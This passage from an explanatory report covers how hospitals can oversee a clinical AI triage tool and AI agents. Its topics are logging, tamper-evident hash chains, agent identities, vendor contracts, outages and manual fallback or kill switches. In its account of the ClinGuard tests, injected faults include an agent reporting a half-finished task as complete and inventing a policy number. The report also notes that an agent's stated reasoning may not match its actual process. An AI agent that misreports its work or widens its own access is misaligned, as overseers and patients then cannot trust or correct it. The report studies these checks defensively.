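The log also has to preserve what was known at the time. *ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) describes a Duke University design for supervising AI agents that coordinate care. The software takes a fingerprint of the patient information before the agent makes a proposal, so reviewers can later judge the proposal by the information available then. The same principle would protect the radiologist. If the vendor sent a corrected flag at 22:45, the log should show that she had opened the scan five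 minutes earlier.

Her "action" is not always a choice to accept or reject the AI's output. When a flag is missing, she reads the next scan in the queue, so the log can record only when she opened it and what she reported. For a report drafted by a language model, the software can keep both the draft and the version she signed.

Doctors' reasons for agreeing or disagreeing with the AI are harder to collect. If the software asked for a reason with every scan, busy doctors would probably pick the first item on the menu. Asking only when they disagree would take less time, but it would make agreeing the easier choice and could strengthen automation bias. A hospital might instead ask for reasons in a random sample of cases, plus every case where the output leads directly to treatment. Recording more detail about patients and staff also makes the log more sensitive.

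### Identities for software agents

If an AI agent orders a second scan through the radiologist's account, the log will record the order as hers. The Council's May guide therefore bars AI systems from using shared human accounts. Each system needs its own identity, such as a service account or a digital certificate, and the hospital must keep an inventory of these identities. The credentials must expire, and an agent must not be able to create new ones or widen its own access.

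For every action, the log must record what the agent did, which data it read or changed, what triggered the action and which human authorised the agent's operation. It should also include the agent's reasoning as far as the technology allows, although this is weak evidence because a language model's explanation may not match the process that produced its action.

The requirement to name the human who authorised the agent is ambiguous. It could mean the manager who approved the agent for use or the doctor who asked it for a draft. They are responsible for different things, so a hospital should record both. This becomes more important when one agent calls another. If the drafting agent asks a scheduling agent to book a scan, and the log contains only the scheduling agent's name, nobody can trace the booking back to the doctor. ClinGuard gives related transactions a shared identifier, which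 would preserve that link.

### Who answers for each step

A hospital could divide responsibility for the head-scan pathway like this:

| Step | Who answers for it | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Radiology department | The right patient under the right name |
| Coding and transfer | Hospital IT | Scans that reach the vendor; codes that match the right patients |
| Model | Vendor | A tested version; prompt notice of faults and changes |
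| Queue | A named radiology manager | A result for every scan sent, and action when results stop |
| Reading | Radiologist | The report on the original scan |
| Treatment | Treating doctor | The decision and what follows from it |

The queue is the step most likely to have no owner, as happened on the weekend when no flags arrived. A manager comparing the number of scans sent with the number of results returned would have noticed the failure within hours.

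The Council's two guides give vendors different roles. In the April guide, vendors share responsibility and take part in quality assurance and incident response, while in the May guide's table of responsibilities, hospital staff only consult them. Two people helped lead both guides, so the difference probably reflects the guides' purposes rather than a dispute. A hospital needs a contract to bind a vendor, because an internal table can assign work only to the hospital's own staff.

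### When the vendor must give notice

The vendor will often be the first to learn that a model has gone wrong, especially if it serves many hospitals. The two guides recommend these contract terms:

| Event | May 2026 guide | April 2026 guide |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of customer data | Within the time set by law and the privacy contract, and no later than 72 hours | For example, 24 to 48 hours for security incidents and 2 days for AI-related breaches |
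| Compromised model, poisoned data or integrity failure | "Without unreasonable delay"; no later than 72 hours where law or contract requires notice | A procedure for reporting degraded performance, with no example of a deadline |
| Planned update | Advance notice under the change process | For example, 30 days, or 72 hours for a security patch |
| Change in the AI supply chain | Within 30 days | Notice, and a right to approve or reject specific subcontractors |

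The 72-hour limit for reporting a compromised model applies only where the law or the contract already requires notice. A faulty update that exposes no patient data may not trigger any breach law, so the deadline may never apply to it if the hospital copies the clause without adding a duty to report such faults elsewhere in the contract. The contract should therefore require notice itself, for example of any known fault that materially changes the tool's results.

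The list of terms also leaves open whether the 72 hours start when the fault occurs, when the vendor discovers it or when the vendor confirms it. In 72 hours, the hospital would send about 90 more head scans. Three days is a long time to leave a faulty triage tool in use, though it may be reasonable for investigating a data breach. The hospital therefore has good reason to ask for same-day notice.

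### Logs that reveal later changes

After a serious error, someone may want to change the log. An engineer who raised the flagging threshold by mistake could edit the entry that records the change, and an ordinary database might keep no trace of the edit.

A hash chain makes such edits visible. A *hash* is the kind of fingerprint used for scans and model files. Each new entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so the hash of entry *n* depends on everything earlier:

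hₙ = H(eₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here eₙ is the content of the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash and H is the hash function. If the engineer changes entry 40, its hash changes and no longer matches the copy stored in entry 41. Anyone who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch.

Wu and colleagues use such a hash chain in ClinGuard and also sign each entry. They point out that this makes tampering evident but not impossible. An insider with enough access could change an entry and recalculate every later hash, or replace both the log and the program that checks it. An insider who also had the signing key could make the new entries look genuine. Deleting the most recent entries is even easier, because the shortened chain remains consistent.

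A hospital can detect such tampering by regularly storing the latest hash where the insider cannot reach it. Suppose the hospital sends the hash to an outside witness every midnight. An insider who rewrites Monday's entries on Wednesday cannot change the hash that the witness received on Monday night, so the rewritten entries will not match it. Entries made since the last midnight can still be changed without detection, and a hospital that considers this too risky can send the hash every hour. ClinGuard also requires storage that does not allow overwriting and a read-only copy for the people who oversee the system.

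The design does not use a blockchain, in which several parties maintain a shared ledger. Wu and colleagues argue that a blockchain would add overhead inside one institution without giving a stronger guarantee, though it might help parties that have no common authority. The hospital and its AI vendor have no common authority, but they could first try exchanging their latest hashes every night, which is simpler and would prevent either from secretly rewriting its past records.

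### What the ClinGuard tests showed

On one workstation, ClinGuard took 656 milliseconds to check a hash chain of 100,000 log entries and less than 0.04 milliseconds to add an entry, however long the chain was. At six entries per scan and 30 scans a day, the head-scan tool would take about a year and a half to produce 100,000 entries. Computing time is therefore not a good reason to leave out a hash chain.

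The rest of ClinGuard checks an agent's proposals before they take effect. In the worked example, an agent arranges a place in a skilled nursing facility for a patient leaving hospital. Fixed rules approve each proposal, send it back for revision, block it or pass it to a person.

The researchers tested the rules on 200 proposals based on computer-generated patients and 100 based on MIMIC-IV records, introducing five faults into each, one at a time. The faults included an invented policy number, outdated patient information and a half-finished task reported as complete. A fault counted as intercepted only if the expected check responded to the altered proposal and not to the original. ClinGuard intercepted 91.1% of the 1,000 faults in the first set and 87.4% of the 500 in the second.

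Most of the misses in the first set were cases with a missing prerequisite. ClinGuard intercepted only 56.5% of these, compared with 99% to 100% of the other four types of fault. The low figure partly reflects the test data, because every original proposal already lacked a required form, so the check often had nothing new to detect. Removing a prerequisite still changed the verdict from revision to an outright block in 95% of cases.

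The high figures are limited evidence because the researchers derived the faults from ClinGuard's own rules. Such a test shows that the rules work as written, but real mistakes may be ones that no rule anticipates. No transaction in the tests reached approval, partly because the data lacked required forms and insurance records, so the tests do not show whether the system would let good proposals through, which it must do if staff are going to use it. ClinGuard has not supervised live care. The researchers do not claim that it improves safety, and they plan a trial at Duke in which hospital units would adopt it at different times.

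### Whether a log makes anyone answerable

*Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) draws on a definition of accountability as the obligation to answer for one's actions or inaction and take responsibility for the consequences. A log provides evidence for that answer, but it does not create the obligation. If the hospital never reviews its log and the contract frees the vendor from liability, even a perfect record of the man's 84-minute wait may have no consequences for anyone. Accountability also requires someone with the authority to demand an explanation and act on it.

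Bagave and colleagues argue for joint accountability because decisions made with AI depend on several parties. In the man's case, the vendor knows what changed in version 3.1, the hospital knows how long scans waited, and the radiologist knows what she saw, so none of them can explain the delay alone. If the hospital looks for one culprit, each party has a reason to withhold information, and the blame may fall on whoever is easiest to identify in the log, usually the person who signed the report. The case for investigating errors jointly seems strong, but it rests on conceptual argument rather than evidence from hospitals that have tried it.

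Clinicians can reasonably object that sharing accountability means taking some of the blame for a system they can't inspect. Bagave and colleagues cite C. Ewuoso (2023), who argues that health professionals cannot be fully accountable for decisions made with opaque AI. Accountability requires control over a decision and awareness of its consequences, and opaque AI makes both difficult.

How far this objection applies depends on what the clinician could have checked. The radiologist could not have known that a scan further down the queue should have been flagged, so it would be unfair to blame her for the delay. She can compare a drafted report with the scan, so it is reasonable to hold her responsible for signing it. A score that predicts which patients will deteriorate falls between these cases, because a doctor can examine the patient but can't see what produced the number. Explanations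 from the AI might help, though Bagave and colleagues regard them as one tool for sharing information, not a complete solution.

Joint accountability can also fail in the opposite way, when each party expects another to act. Researchers disagree about whether the parties should divide responsibilities or hold them jointly. A hospital can do both by giving each task one owner and requiring all the owners to explain a bad outcome together.

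The Council's May guide suggests that legal liability could fall on the hospital, the vendor, the clinician or some combination. For example, if a flawed AI system leads a physician to a wrong diagnosis, the hospital could also be liable because it bought the system. The guide also calls it critical for a hospital to show that clinicians can override the AI. This could protect the hospital but hurt the clinician, because if a log shows that she could have overridden an output, her failure to do so looks like a choice. The April guide warns that vendors may use one-sided contracts to shift risk to hospitals, and it recommends that each side agree to cover certain losses the other incurs. These warnings about what might happen provide little evidence of how judges and juries actually divide the blame.

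People who discuss healthcare AI online seem to care a lot about human responsibility. *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems* analysed 6,514 Reddit posts about these concerns from 14 medical communities. Human oversight was a concern in 31.6% of the posts and clinical safety in about 29%, compared with 1.7% for personally identifiable information. Some users asked who is accountable when AI makes a clinical error. Reddit users are not a representative sample of patients, and these communities include clinicians and students. People who want a doctor in charge may also want the vendor to pay for a faulty model.

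### Reporting errors beyond the hospital

One hospital's log can reveal a fault at that hospital, but twelve delayed scans there might look like bad luck. The same pattern in ten hospitals would point to the model. ECRI (2026), a US patient safety organisation, announced in August that it had extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI. The network, which is free and confidential, has collected reports of problems with medical technology since 1972. ECRI investigates each report and tells the sender what it found.

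ECRI sees a need for this because no central system in healthcare tracks how often AI tools give wrong or misleading outputs, or how often those reach a patient. It surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, or about 11 people, reported that an AI error had reached a patient or affected a care decision. The survey is too small and selective to show how often AI makes mistakes. The 35% who were unsure may be the most informative group, since many of them are responsible for safety. Some may not work with AI outputs, but others may lack the records they would need to tell whether an output was wrong.

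Fear of blame also leaves errors unreported. ECRI's *AI use in diagnostic care, rural care access* (2026) lists a culture of blame among the year's top ten patient safety concerns because it discourages staff from reporting incidents. According to TechTarget (2026), ECRI also attributes underreporting to overly complex reporting systems. A detailed decision log could make the fear of blame worse if managers use it mainly to find someone to discipline. The Council's May guide recommends giving clinicians an easy way to report doubtful AI outputs, separate from ordinary IT support, and having a qualified person review the reports and pass the overall findings to the vendor.

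FDA rules would not require the hospital to report the weekend when no flags arrived if nobody was harmed, but the hospital could voluntarily report it to ECRI's network. *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (Health Data Management, 2026) reported in November that the two organisations would track how AI devices perform in hospitals, and that ECRI was looking for US hospitals to help develop the method. ECRI's chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, also urged buyers to settle in advance how they will detect failures and who can take a device offline. After the bad update, a hospital that had kept the record described above could report the model version, the flagging threshold and the number of bleeds the tool missed. ECRI could then look for the same version in reports from other hospitals.

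## Keeping the AI service available

A clinical AI service has to deliver results in time for the patient's care, but vendors often measure availability by whether their servers respond. If an AI tool correctly detects a stroke but its alert reaches the doctors after they have decided on treatment, the service was unavailable for that patient, even if the servers were running throughout. Straw, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks*, name stroke, cardiac arrest and major trauma as conditions in which delays of minutes to hours can be decisive.

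The head-scan tool needs to return its result before the radiologist opens the scan, which might happen after three minutes on a quiet night and after an hour on a busy evening. A hospital could set a fixed limit, such as five minutes, and measure the share of scans whose results arrive within it. If the vendor returned all of a month's 900 results but 45 took longer than five minutes, the clinical service would have been available for 95% of scans, even though the vendor's servers were available 100% of the time.

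### What the service depends on

| Part | How it can fail | Effect on the head-scan tool |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner | Breakdown, or an update that changes the image format | No new scans, or scans the model rejects |
| Hospital network | Ransomware, or staff disconnecting the network to contain it | Scans can't leave the hospital |
| Identity system, which checks logins and certificates | An expired certificate | The vendor's server refuses every scan |
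| Image archive | A full disk, or an update that breaks the link to the vendor | The vendor receives nothing |
| Cloud host | Overload or a regional outage | Results arrive late or not at all |
| Model | The vendor withdraws a version or shuts it down after finding a fault | No results, or results from a version the hospital hasn't tested |
| Worklist display | Crashed workstations | Results arrive but nobody sees them |

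Some of these failures are side effects of other safeguards. Expiring credentials limit what a thief can do with them, but they also cause an outage on a known date if nobody renews them. Shutting down a suspect model may be the right response, but patients still lose the tool, so the hospital should count those hours as downtime.

The language model that drafts reports is at particular risk of having a version withdrawn, because its vendor may rent a foundation model from another company, which can retire old versions on its own schedule.

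### The arithmetic of downtime

Suppose the tool needs five parts to work at the same time, each is available 99.9% of the time, and their failures are independent. The availability of the whole service is then

0.999⁵ ≈ 0.995

or 99.5%. A year has 8,760 hours, so the service would be down for about 44 of them, compared with about 9 for any single part. With all seven parts in the table, the total would be about 61 hours. The weakest part matters most. If one of the five were available only 99% of the time, the service would be down for about 122 hours.

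At 30 head scans a day, 44 hours of downtime in a year affects about 55 scans. If a tenth of them show bleeds, a model that detects 86.7% of bleeds would have flagged about five. Over the same year, that model would miss about 146 bleeds while working normally, roughly 30 times as many. But an outage removes the tool for every patient at once, possibly when the hospital has lost other systems too, and a bad one can last much longer than 44 hours.

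The assumed 99.9% may also be too high. HealthExec describes a study by Murray Becker and colleagues of a radiology IT system that served six hospitals, ten outpatient centres and some off-hours sites. In 12 months it had 117 unplanned outages, with a median length of 3.5 hours. About 35 lasted more than 12 hours, totalling at least 420 hours, although each outage affected only some of the sites. The most common cause was an interrupted transfer of data between systems, and the head-scan tool depends on such transfers in both directions. Only 3% of the outages severely affected the radiologists' work, partly because the system kept duplicate data.

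### Shared suppliers and cascading failures

The multiplication above assumes that the parts fail independently. This is wrong if, for example, the identity system and the vendor's model run in the same company's cloud. When the tool needs all its parts at the same time, shared failures reduce total downtime because the outages overlap. If all five parts always failed together, the service would be down for 9 hours a year instead of 44.

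A backup provides much less protection if it shares a supplier with the main system. Suppose the hospital buys a second bleed detector and each detector is down 0.1% of the time. If their failures were independent, they would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. If half of each detector's downtime came from a cloud host they both use, they would be down together for about 4.4 hours a year, or 500 times as long.

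The failure of a shared supplier can also disable several clinical systems at once, which is called *concentration risk*. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's May guide describes three forms, in which several AI applications depend on the same foundation model, cloud platform or vendor. It recommends that hospitals record which foundation model each application uses, diversify where feasible, and plan for related systems failing together. However, each new vendor is another company that handles patient data and another connection to maintain. Adding vendors may also not reduce the risk, since two vendors can rent from the same cloud. The hospital needs each product's AI bill of materials to check for shared suppliers.

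In a *cascading failure*, one failure causes others. The Council's example is a triage agent whose failure spreads to the agents that manage beds and staffing. A failure of the head-scan tool could spread this way without anyone noticing. If a bed-management program treated a lack of flags as a lack of urgent patients, it might give away the last intensive-care bed. The guide recommends mapping which AI systems depend on each other and rehearsing for several failing at once.

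### The Microsoft outage of November 2026

A cascading failure that began on 12 November 2026 stopped Microsoft's email service and parts of many other products from working for almost 24 hours. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the failure to a hidden defect in the gateway servers that direct traffic to these services. Three conditions together triggered it: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the messaging service Teams had moved to the same gateways, and North American demand was at its peak.

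The defect had been in place for more than three months. According to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*, Microsoft's tests missed it because they used different traffic patterns and less powerful machines. The transfer of Teams traffic was a routine resilience measure. As servers failed, the system sent their traffic to the remaining ones, and in less than two hours more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive.

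For example, if three of ten servers running at 70% of capacity fail, the other seven must run at 100%. If a fourth fails, the remaining six would have to run at 117%, and every further failure increases the overload. Overload can also disrupt recovery. When Microsoft restarted servers, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again. Recovering each server also took five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026).

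Lowden and Pye (2026) reported in *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* that the outage disrupted NHS trusts, general practices, pharmacies and ambulance services. A union said that staff on the emergency and medical advice lines could not transfer patient data in the usual way, although calls about life-threatening cases were probably unaffected (UA.News, *Microsoft outage affects NHS and UK police*, relaying BBC reporting). The Canadian hospital network Unity Health Toronto said that patient care was not affected (ABC News, *Microsoft Outlook outage impacts governments, courts, hospitals and universities*, 2026). These are early statements from interested organisations, and none is based on published patient data.

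Some organisations also discovered dependencies they might not have listed. One English council's social care portals failed because users could not receive the emails they needed to log in, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Admits Outage Fix 'Is Not Taking as Expected'* (2026). A hospital's AI tool could fail in the same way if clinicians receive their login codes by email.

The outage also affected AI services. Microsoft lists its AI assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, among the affected products. Lowden and Pye note that NHS England agreed in 2026 to provide Copilot to half a million clinicians and support staff. OpenAI and Anthropic reported errors in the connectors that link their models to Microsoft 365. A model can therefore run normally and still be of little use because it can't reach the material it needs. None of these reports measures how losing an AI assistant affected patient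 care.

### Studies of hospital outages and ransomware

Researchers have measured an earlier outage more systematically. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) were already scanning US hospitals' internet addresses every few hours to detect ransomware attacks. Their paper, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, compares the number of systems that responded that day with the number in the previous two weeks. They also checked the connections through which outside software reads health records.

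The paper reports disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34%. Of the 1,098 disrupted services it identifies, 239 were patient-facing, including fetal monitoring and systems for viewing medical scans. About 58% of disruptions ended within 6 hours, and about 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The paper presents these two percentages as shares of services, but they probably describe hospitals, because they match the 553 hospitals that the address scans detected.

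Tully and colleagues observed the hospitals from outside, so they couldn't tell whether staff had found a way to keep working, and they did not measure deaths, delays or other patient outcomes. On 19 July, 128 record connections failed, compared with an average of six a day in the two weeks before the update. Chance would not explain that increase, though some of the disruptions may have had other causes.

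Most evidence on patient outcomes comes from ransomware attacks. In *Hacked to Pieces?*, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) linked a database of attacks on US hospitals to claims from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older people. In an earlier draft, McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay counted 74 attacks on 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021. The number of patients treated fell by 17% to 24% in the first week of an attack and recovered within three weeks, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The Effects of Ransomware Attacks on Hospitals and Patients* (2026).

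Measuring deaths was harder, because patients still in hospital on any given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. The researchers therefore compared these two groups at attacked hospitals and subtracted the difference between the same groups at hospitals that were not under attack. They estimated that an attack raised in-hospital mortality by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the set of comparison hospitals, against an average of about 3.7%.

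The increase of 34% to 38% given in the abstract looks more precise than it is, because the range covers the estimates from the two comparison groups but not their statistical uncertainty. Based on the standard error in the appendix, the 95% confidence interval for the first estimate runs from about 0.4 to 2.1 percentage points. When Neprash and colleagues left out two large attacks that each affected several hospitals, the first estimate fell to 1.15 points and was no longer significant at the 5% level, although the second still was. They found no significant rise in deaths at neighbouring hospitals.

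Straw and colleagues looked for a wider range of harms, collecting 132 from 59 published studies in 13 countries and 184 from posts on Reddit. They linked fetal deaths to failures of remote monitoring. The total of 316 includes disruptions that clinicians on the team considered a risk to patients, so it is not a count of injured people. The studies were too different to combine into a single estimate.

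In 2026, ransomware hit the University of Mississippi Medical Center. Fox News reported that clinics across the state closed, the hospital cancelled elective procedures, and phones and email stopped working. Emergency care continued with disrupted access to medical records. The report included no data on patient outcomes.

### Evidence on losing an AI tool

These studies concern hospital IT in general, and none measures what happens to patients when a hospital loses only an AI tool. Ransomware can disable records, telephones and laboratories together, so the 34% to 38% increase in mortality can't be applied to the loss of a triage tool. The CrowdStrike study could easily have missed such a loss, because its scans were less able to detect services hosted in the cloud. Becker's radiology study is closest to the head-scan pathway, but it covered archives and dictation systems.

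Studies of AI deployments offer a rough substitute. In the deployment cited earlier, the median time to detect a bleed fell from 512 minutes to 19. Losing the tool might bring back the longer wait. The increase could be smaller if other improvements contributed to the drop, or larger if staff had since lost the habit of prioritising scans themselves.

Outages could provide better evidence. A hospital could compare how long patients with bleeds waited during an outage with waits at the same hours in the surrounding weeks. With 44 hours of downtime a year, one hospital would have only five or six bleeds to study. A vendor serving a hundred similar hospitals would have about 550, and it may already have much of the data.

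### How long a hospital can manage without the tool

The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends a dependency assessment for each AI system before it goes live and every year afterwards. The hospital considers how critical the system is, what could replace it and how quickly, and whether staff can still do the work without it. It also estimates the clinical, operational and financial effects of losing the system for 1 hour, 24 hours, 72 hours and 1 week. For the head-scan tool, the estimates might look like this:

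| Outage | Scans without AI triage | Bleeds the tool would have flagged | Other effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1 or 2 | Usually none | Small, unless the queue is already long |
| 24 hours | 30 | 2 or 3 | Covers a night shift, when fewer radiologists may be working |
| 72 hours | 90 | About 8 | May require extra radiologist hours |
| 1 week | 210 | About 18 | Extra staffing becomes a substantial cost |

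These four durations suit a billing system better than a bleed detector. A billing department may hardly notice the first hour of an outage, but a patient with a bleed can lose the benefit of triage within minutes. The longest duration may also be too short. *Resilience in the Face of Disruption*, a commentary on the CrowdStrike failure, puts the average downtime after a successful attack at more than 24 days. In 24 days, the hospital would send about 720 head scans. The hospital could add outages of 15 minutes and one month to its assessment.

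The assessment helps the hospital set two targets. One is the recovery time objective, the longest acceptable outage. The other is the *recovery point objective*, the largest amount of recent data the hospital can accept losing, measured in time. Suppose the hospital backs up the key that matches codes to patients every midnight, and ransomware destroys the working copy at 21:00. The hospital loses the codes for about 26 scans and can't match any flags that arrive for them to patients. A recovery point objective of one hour would require hourly backups and limit the loss to one or two scans.

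Before an AI system returns to use after a security incident, the Council's guide requires the hospital to find and fix the cause, retest the model and review whether affected patients need follow-up. If retesting takes two days, a four-hour recovery time objective is realistic for a lost connection but not for a tampered model. The hospital could set a separate target for each.

### Redundancy, local copies and monitoring

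Redundancy helps most when the backup is unlikely to fail for the same reason as the original. A second server protects against a broken disk, but if it runs the same software, it will have the same software defects. A second vendor's bleed detector avoids some shared defects, but the hospital must test it separately, and it will flag different scans. The Microsoft outage is a good reason to test the switch to a backup at peak load and on the hardware in use.

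A *local copy* of the model, running on the hospital's own computers, would keep working if the internet connection or the vendor's cloud failed. It would not help if ransomware reached those computers or if the radiologists' workstations crashed. The hospital would need hardware, staff to maintain it and a vendor willing to supply the model. If the local copy were an older version or had a different flagging threshold, the tool's results would change during every outage.

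Monitoring can shorten the time before staff respond to an outage, though it can't prevent one. Counting flags is a slow way to detect an outage. With the error rates used earlier, 30 scans a day would produce five or six flags, including false alarms. Even when the tool is working, about 6% of 12-hour periods would pass without a flag, so an alarm that checked each 12-hour period for flags would go off falsely about every eight or nine days. If the vendor returns a message for every scan, software can raise an alarm as soon as one is five minutes late. At night, when an hour may pass between scans, the hospital can send a test scan every 15 minutes and keep it out of the real queue.

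The hospital should track slow results separately from the average. If 95% of results take one minute and 5% take half an hour, the average is still under two and a half minutes.

### Network separation and tested backups

*Network separation* divides a network into zones so that ransomware on an office computer can't easily reach the scanner. Microsoft had safeguards between sections of its network, but a separate fault stopped them from containing an Outlook outage. It now plans smaller failure zones, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026). A hospital should therefore test whether its zones isolate a fault, and whether the scanner, archive and reading workstations can work together when everything else is disconnected. The cloud tool would then stop, but a local copy in the same zone as the archive could continue.

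Updates also need a limit on how many machines they reach at a time. CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to millions of computers at once, and staff had to repair each one by hand. A hospital that controls when it installs updates can try each one on a few workstations first, so that a faulty update leaves the others running.

Backups need to cover more than patient data. To restore the head-scan tool, the hospital would also need the tool's connection settings and certificates, and the key to the patients' codes. It should store at least one copy of all this where ransomware can't reach it. A hospital should also keep some older versions, because a recent backup may contain the fault that caused the outage. Microsoft's usual tools, for example, could not quickly reverse a defect that was already months old.

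Hospitals also need to practise restoring their systems. The National (2026) reports that Ras Al Khaimah Hospital in the United Arab Emirates runs regular recovery exercises, but gives no results. For the head-scan tool, a useful exercise would start with an empty server and end when a test scan produces a flag under the right name in the reading queue. If this takes nine hours and the recovery time objective is four, the hospital must either speed up the restoration or prepare to work without the tool for nine hours.

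## Falling back to human care

A hospital that may have to work without its head-scan tool for nine hours needs to decide beforehand who will look for the urgent scans. It also has to plan how to switch the tool off, since some faults leave it running, and how to bring it back. It could divide the work like this:

| Step | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | IT staff, radiologists and emergency doctors | Respond to alarms, report odd results and note when the trouble began |
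| Decide to stop | Senior radiologist on the shift | Compares the fault with written triggers |
| Remove the AI from the workflow | IT staff | Stop sending scans; clear suspect flags from the queue |
| Tell staff | Radiology manager on call | Messages radiologists, technicians and the emergency department |
| Work manually | Emergency doctors and radiologists | Telephone about suspected bleeds; read those scans first |
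| Review affected patients | Radiologists and the patient safety officer | Check unread scans first, then look for harm from delays |
| Revalidate | Vendor and the hospital's AI lead | Fix the cause and retest the model |
| Return to service | Head of radiology | Approves the restart and watches the first results |

The Health Sector Coordinating Council's May guide divides the work somewhat differently. Security and IT staff activate the fallback or the kill switch, the control that takes the AI offline. The chief information security officer is responsible for security and the chief medical officer for clinical safety. The guide also lists people to consult or inform, including the privacy officer, senior managers and lawyers. The list leaves out the radiologist and emergency doctors on duty, although they do most of the work during a fallback. The "business owner" on the list could be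 the head of radiology, but she may be asleep when the fault appears, so someone on every shift needs the authority to stop the tool.

### Deciding whether to stop

The Council wants incident plans to include clear triggers for taking an AI system out of service. Its plan template gives "accuracy drop >X%" as a sign of model failure, and each hospital has to fill in the number. The template's example is a sepsis model whose sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.60.

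The hospital could stop the head-scan tool without any statistics after one flag on the wrong patient, or one wrong answer on an obvious test scan. An accuracy trigger is slower because, at three bleeds a day, the hospital needs about a week to collect a batch of 20. If the tool normally misses 13.3% of bleeds, it will miss two or three per batch on average, and seven or more in only about one batch in 85, so seven misses would be a reasonable trigger. But even if the tool's sensitivity had fallen to 0.60, about a quarter of batches would have fewer than seven misses.

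Stopping a faulty AI tool isn't always the safest choice. A triage tool that finds 60% of bleeds still moves those patients up the queue, and if the hospital has no working fallback, switching it off would leave every patient with a bleed waiting. The case for stopping is much stronger when nobody knows why the tool is failing or when someone may have tampered with the model, because it could be missing nearly every bleed in one group of patients. The case is even stronger for an AI agent that orders drugs, since a wrong order can harm the patient directly.

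Under the Council's guide, hospitals should ensure that stopping an AI system does not affect clinical workflow or patient safety. Stopping a tool that only rearranges the workflow will inevitably affect the workflow. However, the hospital can start the fallback first and switch the tool off a few minutes later, unless the tool is causing immediate harm.

### Switching off and telling staff

Cutting the connection to the vendor stops new flags, but the old ones stay in the queue. If they are wrong, the patients they moved up are still ahead of everyone else. IT staff need a way to clear the old flags and restore the order of arrival. They also need to put a notice on the reading screen, such as "AI triage off since 21:40", so that nobody takes a missing flag as reassurance.

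The Council wants staff to preserve the model, its settings and its logs as evidence before anyone repairs the system. The hospital can save its own logs, but the vendor holds the model, so the contract must require the vendor to keep a copy.

An AI agent is harder to stop because it may be halfway through a task. Suppose an agent that updates medication lists has cancelled a patient's old blood thinner but not yet entered the new one. Stopping it there would leave the patient with neither. The Council's guide requires a control that can interrupt such a sequence and hold the remaining actions for a person to review, and hospitals must test this control at least once a year. In this example, the reviewer would need to see the cancelled drug as well as the actions still waiting.

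Hospitals can easily neglect to tell staff about security incidents. Thompson, Khalid and colleagues, in *Your imaging may be stone-cold normal, but if they look sick*, interviewed 12 US clinicians about failures of hospital technology, then surveyed 303 clinicians in the US, UK and Canada. Five interviewees were unsure whether their hospital had ever had a security incident. A nurse had learned of one from a patient who worked in the hospital's IT department. Another interviewee described a cyberattack that disabled the telephones and the emergency paging system for days, and said nobody explained to staff afterwards what had happened.

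A useful message about the head-scan tool would state when the fault began, which flags to ignore, what doctors should do now and when the next update will come. AuntMinnie's *ARRS* (2026) reports similar advice from Ellen Sun, a radiologist at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, who recommends structured messages with instructions for the relevant staff. She also suggests a central log of scans, the radiologists who read them, critical findings and when someone reported those findings to the ordering doctor. She gives Microsoft Teams and WhatsApp as examples of channels. A hospital that chose Teams would need a second channel, because the November 2026 outage affected parts of many Microsoft products. Patients' names do not belong in an ordinary WhatsApp group.

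### Older models, fixed rules and blocked outputs

The hospital could replace the failed model with other software. If an update caused the fault, the vendor might restore the previous version. Alternatively, the worklist could use a fixed rule that moves up any head scan whose order mentions both a fall and a blood thinner. These substitutes can shorten the time that staff work without help, but they can fail too. An older model is no use when the link to the vendor is broken, and the fixed rule misses a patient whose doctor typed only "confused" on the order. The hospital has to test a substitute before it needs one, and still needs a way for people to find urgent scans if the substitute stops.

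*CareGraph* (Ghawate and Patil, 2026) describes a prototype that summarises a person's health records to help them prepare for a discussion with a clinician. Fixed rules calculate trends and look for missing information, and a language model then writes a summary in which every finding must cite approved evidence. If the model fails, the software can use a summary built by the fixed rules alone, if its operators have allowed this. If the model cites evidence that doesn't exist, the run stops. A separate set of safety rules can block a finished summary.

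In a trial with 80 computer-generated patients, the software produced a readable summary for 78. One run stopped because the model cited a source label that was not on the approved list. The safety rules blocked another summary, apparently by mistake, because it sensibly suggested confirming a drug's dose, frequency and start date. Ghawate and Patil had switched off the rule-based substitute for this trial, so it does not show whether the software can switch to that substitute successfully. In a separate check, rule-based summaries for 80 patients all had the right structure and valid evidence, but no clinician judged whether they were useful. The rules for trends agreed with the expected answer in 83% of 1,700 test cases, so a substitute that relied on them would also make mistakes.

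Blocking a bad output protects the reader from it, but doesn't provide the care that the output was supposed to support. For two of the 80 patients, nobody received a summary. That would matter little before a routine appointment. But if the hospital added head scans to the reading queue only after the AI had returned a result, blocking a doubtful result would also keep the scan out of the queue. The tool in the example avoids this because it only moves up scans that are already in the queue.

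### What the sector council requires

For manual fallback, the Council's guide requires a written procedure for working without the AI, a test at least once a year, and training after which staff demonstrate that they can carry out the procedure. It recommends but does not require enough staff and equipment to keep working manually for a period that matches the recovery time objective. A hospital could therefore meet every mandatory requirement and still have too few trained staff on duty during an outage.

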